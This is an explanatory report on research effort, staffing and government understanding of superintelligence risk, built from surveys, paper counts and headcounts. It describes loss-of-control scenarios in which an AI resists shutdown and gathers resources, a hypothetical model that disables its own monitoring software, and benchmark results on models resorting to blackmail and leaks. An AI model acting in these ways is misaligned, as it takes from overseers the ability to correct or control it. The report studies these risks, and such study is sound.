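# How much research and government attention goes to superintelligence risk, and how well policymakers understand it

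## What superintelligence risk is, and how attention, understanding and preparedness differ

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody had built such a system by December 2026. Superintelligence risk is the possibility that people would be unable to control one, perhaps leading to human extinction. Many who study this risk say that too few researchers work on it, and that governments neither understand it nor are prepared for it. There is evidence on each claim, but much of it measures something slightly different from the claim itself, so the terms need to be defined carefully first.

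Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks, is a lower bar than superintelligence. Definitions vary, sometimes widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defined AGI for its respondents as systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists" (STEM is science, technology, engineering and mathematics), which sounds closer to superintelligence than to ordinary human ability. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) instead surveyed respondents about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

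### How people could lose control

The argument starts with how fast AI could improve. If AI systems come to do most research, including research on AI, each improvement could help produce the next, and a machine slightly better than people might soon become much better. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about a version of this idea, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from universities and from frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, although the academics doubted explosive growth more than the lab researchers did.

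Speed would matter less if AI systems reliably pursued what their developers or users intend. Getting them to do so is called alignment. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the difficulty by saying that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Grace and colleagues showed Russell's argument to a group of researchers, 54% of whom called the problem very important or among the most important in the field. 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but on the whole the group did not think it more valuable to work on now than those other problems.

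A faulty goal becomes dangerous through what researchers call instrumental convergence. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and has plenty of resources, so a capable system might resist shutdown and gather resources even though nobody gave it those aims. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who adds that human bodies are useful material and that people depend on many more resources around them. Such a system could therefore cause human extinction without any hostility towards humans. The usual remedy is to notice the fault and switch the machine off, but this might fail against a system that plans better than its overseers.

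The step about seeking resources and power is probably the weakest. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, and "take actions to attain power" was the only one that the median respondent gave less than a 50% chance.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a common definition, "situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", but disputes the usual assumption that the AI gains whatever control humans lose. People could lose control of things they care about, such as a reliable food supply, through disruption alone. Loss of control does not require superintelligence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) examines cases in which AI was only one component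 of a control system that failed. It also treats loss of control over the most advanced AI as a path to extinction, lasting disempowerment or irreversible collapse.

Misuse is a different problem from losing control of AI. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, uses short definitions of both from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023). "Malicious use" means that people deliberately use powerful AI to cause widespread harm, for instance by getting its help with a deadly pathogen. In these cases the AI does what its user intends. "Rogue AI" refers to the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans. Present harms such as bias belong in neither group. For example, a model trained on skewed hiring records may mark down women's applications, which does real damage, but the employer can withdraw the model once somebody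 notices.

These distinctions affect any count of attention or research. A parliamentary inquiry into deepfakes counts as attention to AI, but not to superintelligence. Capability research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more, while "safety research" can mean any work that makes AI less harmful, including work on bias, or only work on severe risks.

### What researchers think the odds are

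Nobody can measure the probability of such an event directly, so researchers have mostly polled one another. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an early poll, when some people worried about superintelligence and others dismissed it as science fiction. The best-known polls since then come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023 it wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, took part. Most respondents saw one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

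| What respondents put a probability on | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Half of those who answered the general question therefore gave 5% or more, and this was the figure newspapers reported. The Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) applied it to superintelligence, although that word appears in none of the three questions.

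In the middle row of the table, the median probability of extinction through a failure to control AI is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because the first is one of the ways the second could happen and so cannot be likelier. Different people answered each version, so no individual need have contradicted themselves. Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outdo humans at every *task* by 2047, but a 50% chance that they would be able to do every *occupation* only by 2116.

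The answers behind the median also vary widely. Kauk reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to the general question and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Kauk then put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%, probably because the models repeat published estimates. A legislator's aide who asks a chatbot will get the impression of an agreement that does not exist among humans.

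Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will one day exist, which not every researcher accepts, and Dietterich thought that almost any answer to those could support an alarming conclusion. That objection doesn't apply to the three questions in the table, because none of them contains that instruction. His doubt that most respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis is harder to answer. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, objected that the questions about extinction gave no mechanism for it.

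Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied to critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. More tellingly, respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%. The matching medians are good evidence that worried researchers were not heavily overrepresented. But they give little support to 5% as a forecast, since some of these respondents could not remember ever thinking about the subject. AI Impacts also concedes that the answers do not separate literal extinction from severe disempowerment, and that extinction's share may be low.

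An open question brings out something else. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. When they asked for the one thing that most worried people about AI, only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use came top with 10.6%, and bias drew 4.5%. O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts framing undermines the value of its findings; AI Impacts, in turn, points to their response rate of 4%. (They report 7.6% themselves, but that counts every survey that someone started, and the responses they analysed come to about 4% of the invitations.)

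The two results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty can still worry most about fraud or lost jobs. The surveys suggest that AI researchers as a group take the risk seriously but have other concerns that matter to them at least as much. The surveys do not provide a figure that a government could use to set a budget.

### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 people, most of them academics, to find out what lies behind the spread. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own (37% of the whole sample agreed) and that people can always turn off a system that misbehaves (35%). Those who saw an "uncontrollable agent" expected drives towards self-preservation and control to emerge by themselves (51%). Respondents therefore disagreed about instrumental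 convergence, and they also disagreed about feasibility. Only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI, and 42% called AGI too far away to be worth worrying about. These answers date from before February 2025 and might well be different today.

Field's explanation is that sceptics often do not know the literature. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but the detailed results show that this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

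I̶t is a suggestive pattern, and a thin basis for the conclusion.

The correlations between familiarity and belief are weak, none stronger than 0.30, and causation could run the other way, since people who already find the risk plausible have more reason to read about it. Field also had respondents read short passages, some arguing that the danger is real, and their opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main obstacle, the passages would probably have changed them more. Still, 77% of the sample agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a share large enough that it must include some who thought AGI too distant to worry about.

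### The claim of neglect

Complaints that people ignore such dangers predate the present AI boom. Bostrom (2002) wrote in *Existential risks* that some of the gravest threats to humanity "have gone almost unrecognized". In a 2007 passage quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Jason Matheny extended the point to governments, writing that policymakers may not plan far beyond the current administration and that risk assessments rarely put a value on future generations.

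Bostrom's joking comparison between research on human extinction and research on dung beetles became well known. In a 2013 essay, he reported that a search of Scopus, a database of academic papers, returned about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* described the comparison as a bit high-handed, but a later search produced a similar ratio. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, reports that this search, in March 2020, found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction.

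These figures depend heavily on the search terms. The same search in 2020 turned up 7,166 papers on genocide, and the chapter criticizes Bostrom's terms as too narrow to catch existing research on mass death. A forum post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, added asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and several other phrases, which brought the total to 1,180, still short of the 1,830 papers on dung beetles. Adding "mass extinction" raised the total to more than twice the dung beetle figure, but nearly all of those papers concerned natural history. "Human extinction" also covers every cause, and a paper on how to align an AI system need never use the phrase, so Bostrom's count reveals very little about how many people work on superintelligence.

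### Attention, understanding and preparedness

Criticism of how governments handle superintelligence risk tends to conflate attention, understanding and preparedness. Attention is the time, words, money and legislative effort that a government gives to a subject. Understanding means knowing what the claimed risk is, what evidence bears on it and how to judge competing accounts of it. Preparedness means having the information, legal powers, people and rehearsed plans to prevent a harmful event or respond to one.

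A legislature that debated superintelligence every week would rank high in any count of speeches. But if it employed no technical staff, its members might cite the 5% figure as if it were a measurement, or pass a law on deepfakes in the belief that it dealt with loss of control, and nobody there could correct them. More debate might even make this worse, because members would be learning the subject from each other.

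A government can understand the risk without being able to act on it. For example, an agency might have forty good engineers but no legal power. If its staff tested a new model and found that it disables the software that monitors it, they would understand exactly why that is alarming. They could write to the developer, but they could not delay the release or demand to see the next model, and if the developer stopped answering, the testing would stop too. The staff would score well on a test of their understanding, but that test would not measure whether the government could do anything.

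Speeches, bills and budgets are evidence of attention. Finding out what officials understand requires testing or interviewing them, and judging preparedness requires examining statutes, staffing and exercises. Attention may eventually lead to understanding, and understanding to new powers, but neither step is automatic. A state can also be prepared without having paid attention to superintelligence. For example, it might be able to cut the power to a data centre under an emergency law whose drafters never thought about AI, and a search of its parliamentary record for "superintelligence" would not find that law.

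## What counts as safety research, and its share of AI papers

Safety research of every kind makes up about 2% of AI articles across the whole literature. A narrower kind of safety work made up about 8% of papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026. Work on the few topics closest to loss of control makes up less than 0.5% of papers at the three main conferences since 2019. Because these figures depend heavily on which papers are counted, someone could choose one to argue that the field is neglected or that it isn't.

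### Broad and narrow definitions

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University group that tracks scientific publishing, gives a detailed definition of the broad sense. It covers work on getting AI systems to do what they were built for in real use "with minimal adverse side effects". Safety has to be the main subject, so an unrelated paper that ends with a paragraph on social impact does not qualify. Robustness, explainability, alignment, monitoring and unwanted bias all count, so a paper on how to stop a self-driving car from misreading road signs is safety research. Most privacy research does not count, nor do philosophical arguments about what fairness is. Public policy research rarely counts, so a paper proposing a treaty on superintelligence probably wouldn't.

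*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) defines safety research in the narrow sense as research on "aligning, interpreting, or securing highly capable systems" against misaligned goals, misuse, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, and other catastrophes. Silva and Oduro took this definition from the safety policies of frontier labs and from published research agendas. They argue that it leaves out harm to Black people, but they adopted it because it governs which risks the labs act on.

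Even the narrow sense is wider than superintelligence, since it takes in misuse as well as loss of control.

### Hard cases

Interpretability is research on what happens inside a model. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, counted it as safety because people who understand a system can better predict what it will do. They looked for groups of papers that cite one another and kept eight, containing 15,197 papers, on interpretability, robustness and reward learning (methods by which a machine learns what its objective should be). They found it much harder to decide what counted as interpretability than what counted as robustness. For example, they left out research on robots that move in ways people can anticipate, and they struggled to classify a group of papers on language models, because studying how a model represents language both explains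 the model and helps people build a better one.

ETO counts explainability research of every kind, while Silva and Oduro divide it into three classes. They count general insight into how models reason as safety research, even if the model is a toy. Explaining to someone why an algorithm refused them a loan counts as AI ethics, and explanations of narrow systems, such as an image classifier, go into a separate class for reliability. This choice affects the totals more than any other, because interpretability is the largest topic in the narrow counts. Those counts give a paper on how a tiny network adds two numbers the same weight as a paper on detecting deception by a large model.

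Training on human feedback is harder to classify. People rate a model's answers, and developers then train the model to produce answers like the ones rated highly. Both definitions count this as alignment, but companies also use it to turn a raw language model into a product that customers enjoy using. A lab could publish nearly the same paper whether it wanted a better chatbot or was worried about losing control of its models.

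Adversarial robustness concerns inputs designed to make a system fail. For example, a few small stickers on a stop sign can make an image system read it as a speed limit sign. ETO counts work on such inputs as safety research. Silva and Oduro count it only for language models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), and class the stop sign example as reliability. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes", and by that definition a defence against a deliberate attacker looks more like security. The same paper could therefore be classified as safety, reliability or security, depending on the definition used.

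The disagreement over fairness research is about values as well as classification. ETO counts work on unwanted bias in working systems as safety research. The narrow definition classifies work on bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treats the bias mainly as a frontier safety problem. Silva and Oduro object that such a rule determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". Of their 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities. They concede that their own sorting rule produces some of that result, so they also checked the wording of abstracts regardless of how the papers were classified. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only three use safety vocabulary to describe the harm.

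Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped the co-authors of 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. A count of research on superintelligence has to leave out most fairness research, because bias is a different problem from loss of control.

### Safety work that also makes models more useful

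Some research improves both safety and capability, and a company could present capability work as safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this "safetywashing" in a paper of the same name and proposed a way to detect it. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, so the criticism came from inside the field.

The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary tests of ability, such as mathematics and medical exam questions. They put the standardised scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and found the single direction along which the models differed most (the first principal component, PC1). This direction accounted for about 71% of the variation. The capability score of model i is (B · PC1)ᵢ, a weighted sum of its standardised scores.

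Next they ranked the models by this score and by their results on each safety test, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. The correlation is 100% when the rankings match exactly, about zero when they are unrelated, and negative when more capable models do worse. Two ordinary capability tests had a correlation of 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

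| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts (used in research on oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Few common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions for different social groups | 33.2% |
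| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Few guesses based on stereotypes | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Little power-seeking in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Little echoing of the user's opinion | −66.8% |

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post, reports that about half of the tests Ren and colleagues examined correlated highly with general capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its TruthfulQA score go up, and announce progress on safety without having done any safety research. Ren and colleagues describe a real case in which Google DeepMind reported results on an easier version of the BBQ bias test as a safety measure. The test's designers had meant that version only as a comparison, and its correlation with capability was 76.8%.

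The argument applies most strongly to human feedback and scalable oversight. The case for counting scalable oversight as safety research is that somebody will have to supervise a superhuman system, and unaided people by definition can't. But Ren and colleagues point out that labs will need better-than-human feedback anyway to keep improving their models, so the research may simply be capability work for a later stage. Similarly, training a model on human feedback will tend to make it smarter, because people prefer smart assistants.

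But the correlations describe tests, and they apply only partly to the research that uses those tests. Researchers on oversight use GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to see whether people can get correct answers out of a model that knows more than they do. More capable models score higher on it (the correlation is 77.7%), but the questions could still show which of two supervision methods works better with the same model. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the Brier score, which measures how good a model's stated probabilities are. Its correlation with accuracy across models is 95.5%, yet it can be a fair way to compare two techniques on one model. A high correlation is therefore a strong reason to distrust a company's headline number, but a weaker reason to exclude a whole topic from safety research. Ren and colleagues answer that current tests of oversight don't isolate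 anything specific to safety, which was a reasonable complaint in 2024.

Later work, mostly on agents, suggests that safety does not always improve with capability. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that a more capable model can be less safe, since GPT-5 might help someone design a weapon, which GPT-2 could not have done. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found early evidence in several that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), another review, concluded that gains in capability and safety are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safety helped more than scaling alone would predict.

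Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and found that whether a benchmark measures safety or general capability can depend on the metric, even within one benchmark. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and classifies each as safe or unsafe. Accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records correctly classified had a correlation of only 0.16. On R-Judge's headline metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results. In a separate set of fictional scenarios, models with more knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (a correlation of −0.44).

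All of these panels are small. Wang and colleagues initially found a strong trade-off between two of their benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but it disappeared when they had 18 models.

Safety and capability research cannot be cleanly separated, and most people who count papers have not tried to separate them. Silva and Oduro cite the safetywashing argument as their reason for putting general reliability work in a separate category, but they still count training on human feedback and scalable oversight as safety.

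### The broad count

Analysts first read articles and marked which ones met ETO's definition. ETO then wrote simple rules, based on keywords and other clues, to imitate those judgements, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked an article as safety research. It used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, trained a classifier on the labels, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its database. The classifier makes mistakes, including false positives, and ETO presents the results as estimates.

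ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, which made up 2% of all AI research. Annual output roughly quadrupled over that period, growing by 315%. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over that period, and safety's share of AI research was still about 2%.

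Those shares are averages over six years, and they hide a rise. ETO's *The state of global AI research* put the whole field at about 1.2 million articles in 2017–2022 and found that its output had a little more than doubled. If safety research quadrupled while AI research doubled, the share in the last year must have been well above the share in the first, perhaps nearly twice as high. (The rounded totals also give 2.5% rather than 2%, which is a fair indication of how precise these figures are.)

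Newer data suggest a slow increase since then. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors for 2019–2024, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly a tenth of AI research, which implies around two million AI articles overall. Safety articles would therefore be a little under 3% of AI research.

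Very little of this concerns superintelligence. The prominent groups of papers ETO picked out covered data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias, and detecting inputs unlike the training data. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review that defined safety about as broadly, found that a significant portion of the research was about safe reinforcement learning, which means training machines by trial and error without accidents. The ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's newest data include Robert Bosch, the car-parts maker, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, presumably because much of those two companies' work appears on their own websites and never enters a database of scholarly articles. ETO warns that readers with longer-term concerns may have a different body of research in mind.

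Semafor, a news site, published the first of these results in 2024 and added a comparison between countries. Safety accounted for 5% of AI papers by American authors in 2017–2021 and 1% of those by Chinese authors, although the data omit articles that appeared only in Chinese. Semafor's reporter was not sure that 2% was low, because 30,000 papers seemed to him a lot for such a young technology. He asked how many people had written about car safety before the Model T. He also noted that ETO's parent centre had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk. That funding could suggest a motive to make safety look neglected, but ETO chose a very broad definition of safety research, which makes the field look larger.

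### The narrow count

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 study posted on the forum LessWrong, covered all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: frontier safety and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the frontier safety class, then sorted those into 17 topics.

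| Year | Safety research as a share of the total | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

Safety research is no longer rare at the venues where machine-learning researchers publish. Its share of papers rose about 25-fold in seven years, and 2026 already had more safety papers than any earlier year, even with one conference not yet counted.

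The narrow definition gives a larger share than ETO's broad one because the denominators differ. ETO divides by all AI research, including those 200,000 medical articles, whereas the three conferences publish work on machine learning itself. The two percentages therefore can't usefully be compared.

Silva and Oduro counted 69,290 papers at ten conferences, including these three, and found a similar rise, from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. In 2025, safety papers outnumbered ethics papers for the first time, by 1,282 to 1,213. The two counts used nearly the same four classes and language models from the same family, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Silva and Oduro also tried a second, unrelated model on a sample. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to count a paper as safety or ethics at all, but their agreement on whether that concern was a main goal or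 a side note was only moderate after correcting for chance.

Searching by keyword finds quite different papers. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. They defined safety more broadly, including robustness and explainability, yet the papers they found with safety terms alone made up only 2.8% of the total. Their data lacked NeurIPS and ICML for 2025, when safety papers were most common, and a keyword list will miss papers that use other words. Silva and Oduro compared the two sets of labels and found that, of 1,882 papers Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety, 27% met the narrow definition. Another 31% were classed as reliability and 32% as general machine learning, where "safety" often meant something else, such as caution in a learning algorithm.

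The LessWrong study also searched the full text of the safety papers for links to dedicated safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. It found such links in five of the nine papers from 2019 (56%) and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available (16%). The post calls this share "slightly shrinking", which understates the fall, though nine papers are too few for a good baseline. The organisations now publish far more, but output from researchers outside them has grown faster.

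The data don't settle whether this is good news for anyone who thought the subject was confined to a small circle. Most of the growth might be in work that ordinary machine-learning researchers find natural, such as attacking chatbots and fixing the weaknesses they find, while the circle still does most of the work on loss of control. The study has no score for relevance to extinction or loss of control, because its language model judged that badly, and it may have missed about a tenth of the organisational links.

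The study's largest gap is in its coverage, because much safety research appears only as preprints, workshop papers, company reports or blog posts. The study therefore measures how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning, and it probably understates the total amount of safety research by a wide margin.

### How many papers concern loss of control

The study's list of topics allows a rough estimate. Five of them deal fairly directly with machines that might pursue the wrong goals or escape supervision:

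- scalable oversight, with 164 papers
- scheming and deception, meaning models that hide what they are doing, with 34
- agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-seeking systems, with 27
- control, meaning ways to contain a model that may be misaligned, with 9
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it, with 5

They total 239 papers. That is about 10% of the 2,328 safety papers and 0.4% of all 55,794.

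This selection is illustrative, and other people would choose differently. Someone persuaded by the safetywashing argument would drop scalable oversight, which is more than two-thirds of the total. Others would add interpretability because they think we can't trust an advanced model until we can read its internal workings. The table starts with the strictest selection and adds topics in steps.

| Topics included | Papers | Share of safety papers | Share of all papers |
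|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming, agent foundations, control, model organisms | 75 | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| Adding scalable oversight | 239 | 10.3% | 0.43% |
| Adding monitoring and tests for dangerous capabilities | 347 | 14.9% | 0.62% |
| Adding alignment training | 804 | 34.5% | 1.4% |
| Adding interpretability | 1,461 | 62.8% | 2.6% |
| All 17 topics | 2,328 | 100% | 4.2% |

Counting interpretability and alignment training as safety research raises its share of AI papers from well under 1% to 2.6%. These are also the topics whose purpose is hardest to judge from an abstract. Silva and Oduro found that 37% of safety abstracts describe no harm of any kind, so a reader often can't tell whether a paper was meant to prevent a catastrophe, improve a product or satisfy curiosity.

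In their own data, the figure for the same five topics is lower, at 169 of 2,182 safety papers (7.7%), or 0.24% of all papers. They also report that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. The number of agent foundations papers changed little, from about six to about eight, but their share fell because the number of other safety papers grew.

Under the strictest definitions of safety research, missing coverage matters more than the exact definition. The conferences had only nine papers on control in eight years, but people who work on control tend to belong to organisations that publish reports and preprints, and a count of conference papers would miss most of that work. The low count therefore doesn't show that only a handful of people study control.

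### What the frontier labs publish

Frontier labs do a good deal of the safety research. Google DeepMind appears on 107 of the safety papers in the LessWrong study, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, often because a lab employee advised an outside team.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) measured how much of AI companies' research is about safety, which they defined broadly to include reliability. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. For the companies, they report 383 safety and reliability papers and 2,157 generative AI papers. The safety share is 18% if the 2,157 papers include the 383, as the label suggests. It is 15% if the two groups are separate, which they must be for the paper's totals to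 add up to 9,439. The corresponding shares for the universities are 13% and 12%.

The companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of their papers dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance, where Strauss and colleagues think models already in use do harm. People worried about superintelligence may welcome the focus on alignment and testing, although "alignment" here again includes the training that makes chatbots helpful.

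*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) estimated how the share of safety research at three AI labs changed over time. The analyst collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, then used a language model to classify each by its title alone as safety, capabilities or something else. The estimated share of safety research rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety. The analyst suggested that people judging only by recent output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally on safety.

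The trend for Anthropic may well be an artefact of incomplete data. A reader of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment research site, which the analyst had not searched. The analyst agreed and said a second version would probably have to include them. The labs are also hard to compare, because DeepMind's index lists ordinary papers, many on science unrelated to language models, while the other two companies choose a few results for their front pages.

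Another commenter pointed out that frontier labs rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a stronger model, but are often willing to publish safety research. The unpublished work is therefore mostly capability research, so the published record overstates the share of the labs' research that goes to safety, and better searching would not correct this. The analyst had assumed that labs would publish successful capability results after about six months, but the commenter replied that they mostly don't.

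## How many people work on AI safety

An analyst who went through the field organisation by organisation estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. The true number is probably higher, perhaps a few thousand. Headcounts include people whom the conference counts miss, such as employees who write only company reports or blog posts. But they involve a lot of guesswork, and the frontier labs have declined to provide real numbers.

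### Counting one organisation at a time

The analyst counted people working on AI safety twice, in 2022 and in September 2025. Both counts are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time researchers count as one. For the 2025 list, the analyst searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then looked at each one's team page, staff on LinkedIn and published work. The final number for each organisation was an intuitive guess.

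| Kind of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and campaigning | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

More than half of the 70 entries on the technical list have five people or fewer, and two of them are individual researchers. The non-technical list is varied, with 40 people at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and 20 at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. Both lists also include government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

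The analyst gave each organisation on the technical list one label, which shows roughly what its people work on. The entries add up to 122 people at interpretability organisations and 100 at organisations that test models for dangerous behaviour. About 20 people are at organisations labelled control or agent foundations, two of the topics closest to loss of control. That figure undercounts the people who work on those topics, because all 40 people listed at Anthropic are counted under interpretability, whatever they actually do.

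### Why the total is probably too low

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, in Berkeley, objected that the analyst had counted only people who work at AI safety organisations. Much safety work happens elsewhere, especially in universities. For example, a professor who spends half her time on alignment and half on making language models faster would not be counted, because no organisation on the list employs her. The researcher added that most Chinese institutes were missing, including some with "safety" in their names, and that the Berkeley centre had about 18 technical people, not the 10 listed. The analyst agreed with the main point.

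The list also overcounted some groups. Apart Research, which runs research sprints, appeared twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. Someone from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, said perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on anything relevant to very advanced AI. The omissions probably matter more, because an overcounted institute adds twenty people at most, while the missing groups include much of academia and nearly all of China.

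Another critic noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising. In 2022 the analyst put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, but by 2025 the figure for 2016 was above 100. The critic reasoned that if this continued, the current estimate of 600 technical researchers would have to be raised by 50–100%, to between 900 and 1,200. This argument is weakened by the fact that part of the increase came from a change in method. In 2022 the analyst assumed that each organisation had started with one person and grown steadily. The 2025 version gives each organisation its present staff for every year since its founding, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company opened.

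80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimates that a few thousand people work on the major risks from AI. That is consistent with the figure of 1,100 if at least half of those people work outside the organisations on the list, which seems plausible given what the critics found missing.

### Safety staff at the frontier labs

The labs have the largest safety teams but publish the least about their size. For the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked four of them for figures and got none. Olson then turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which found that 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy.

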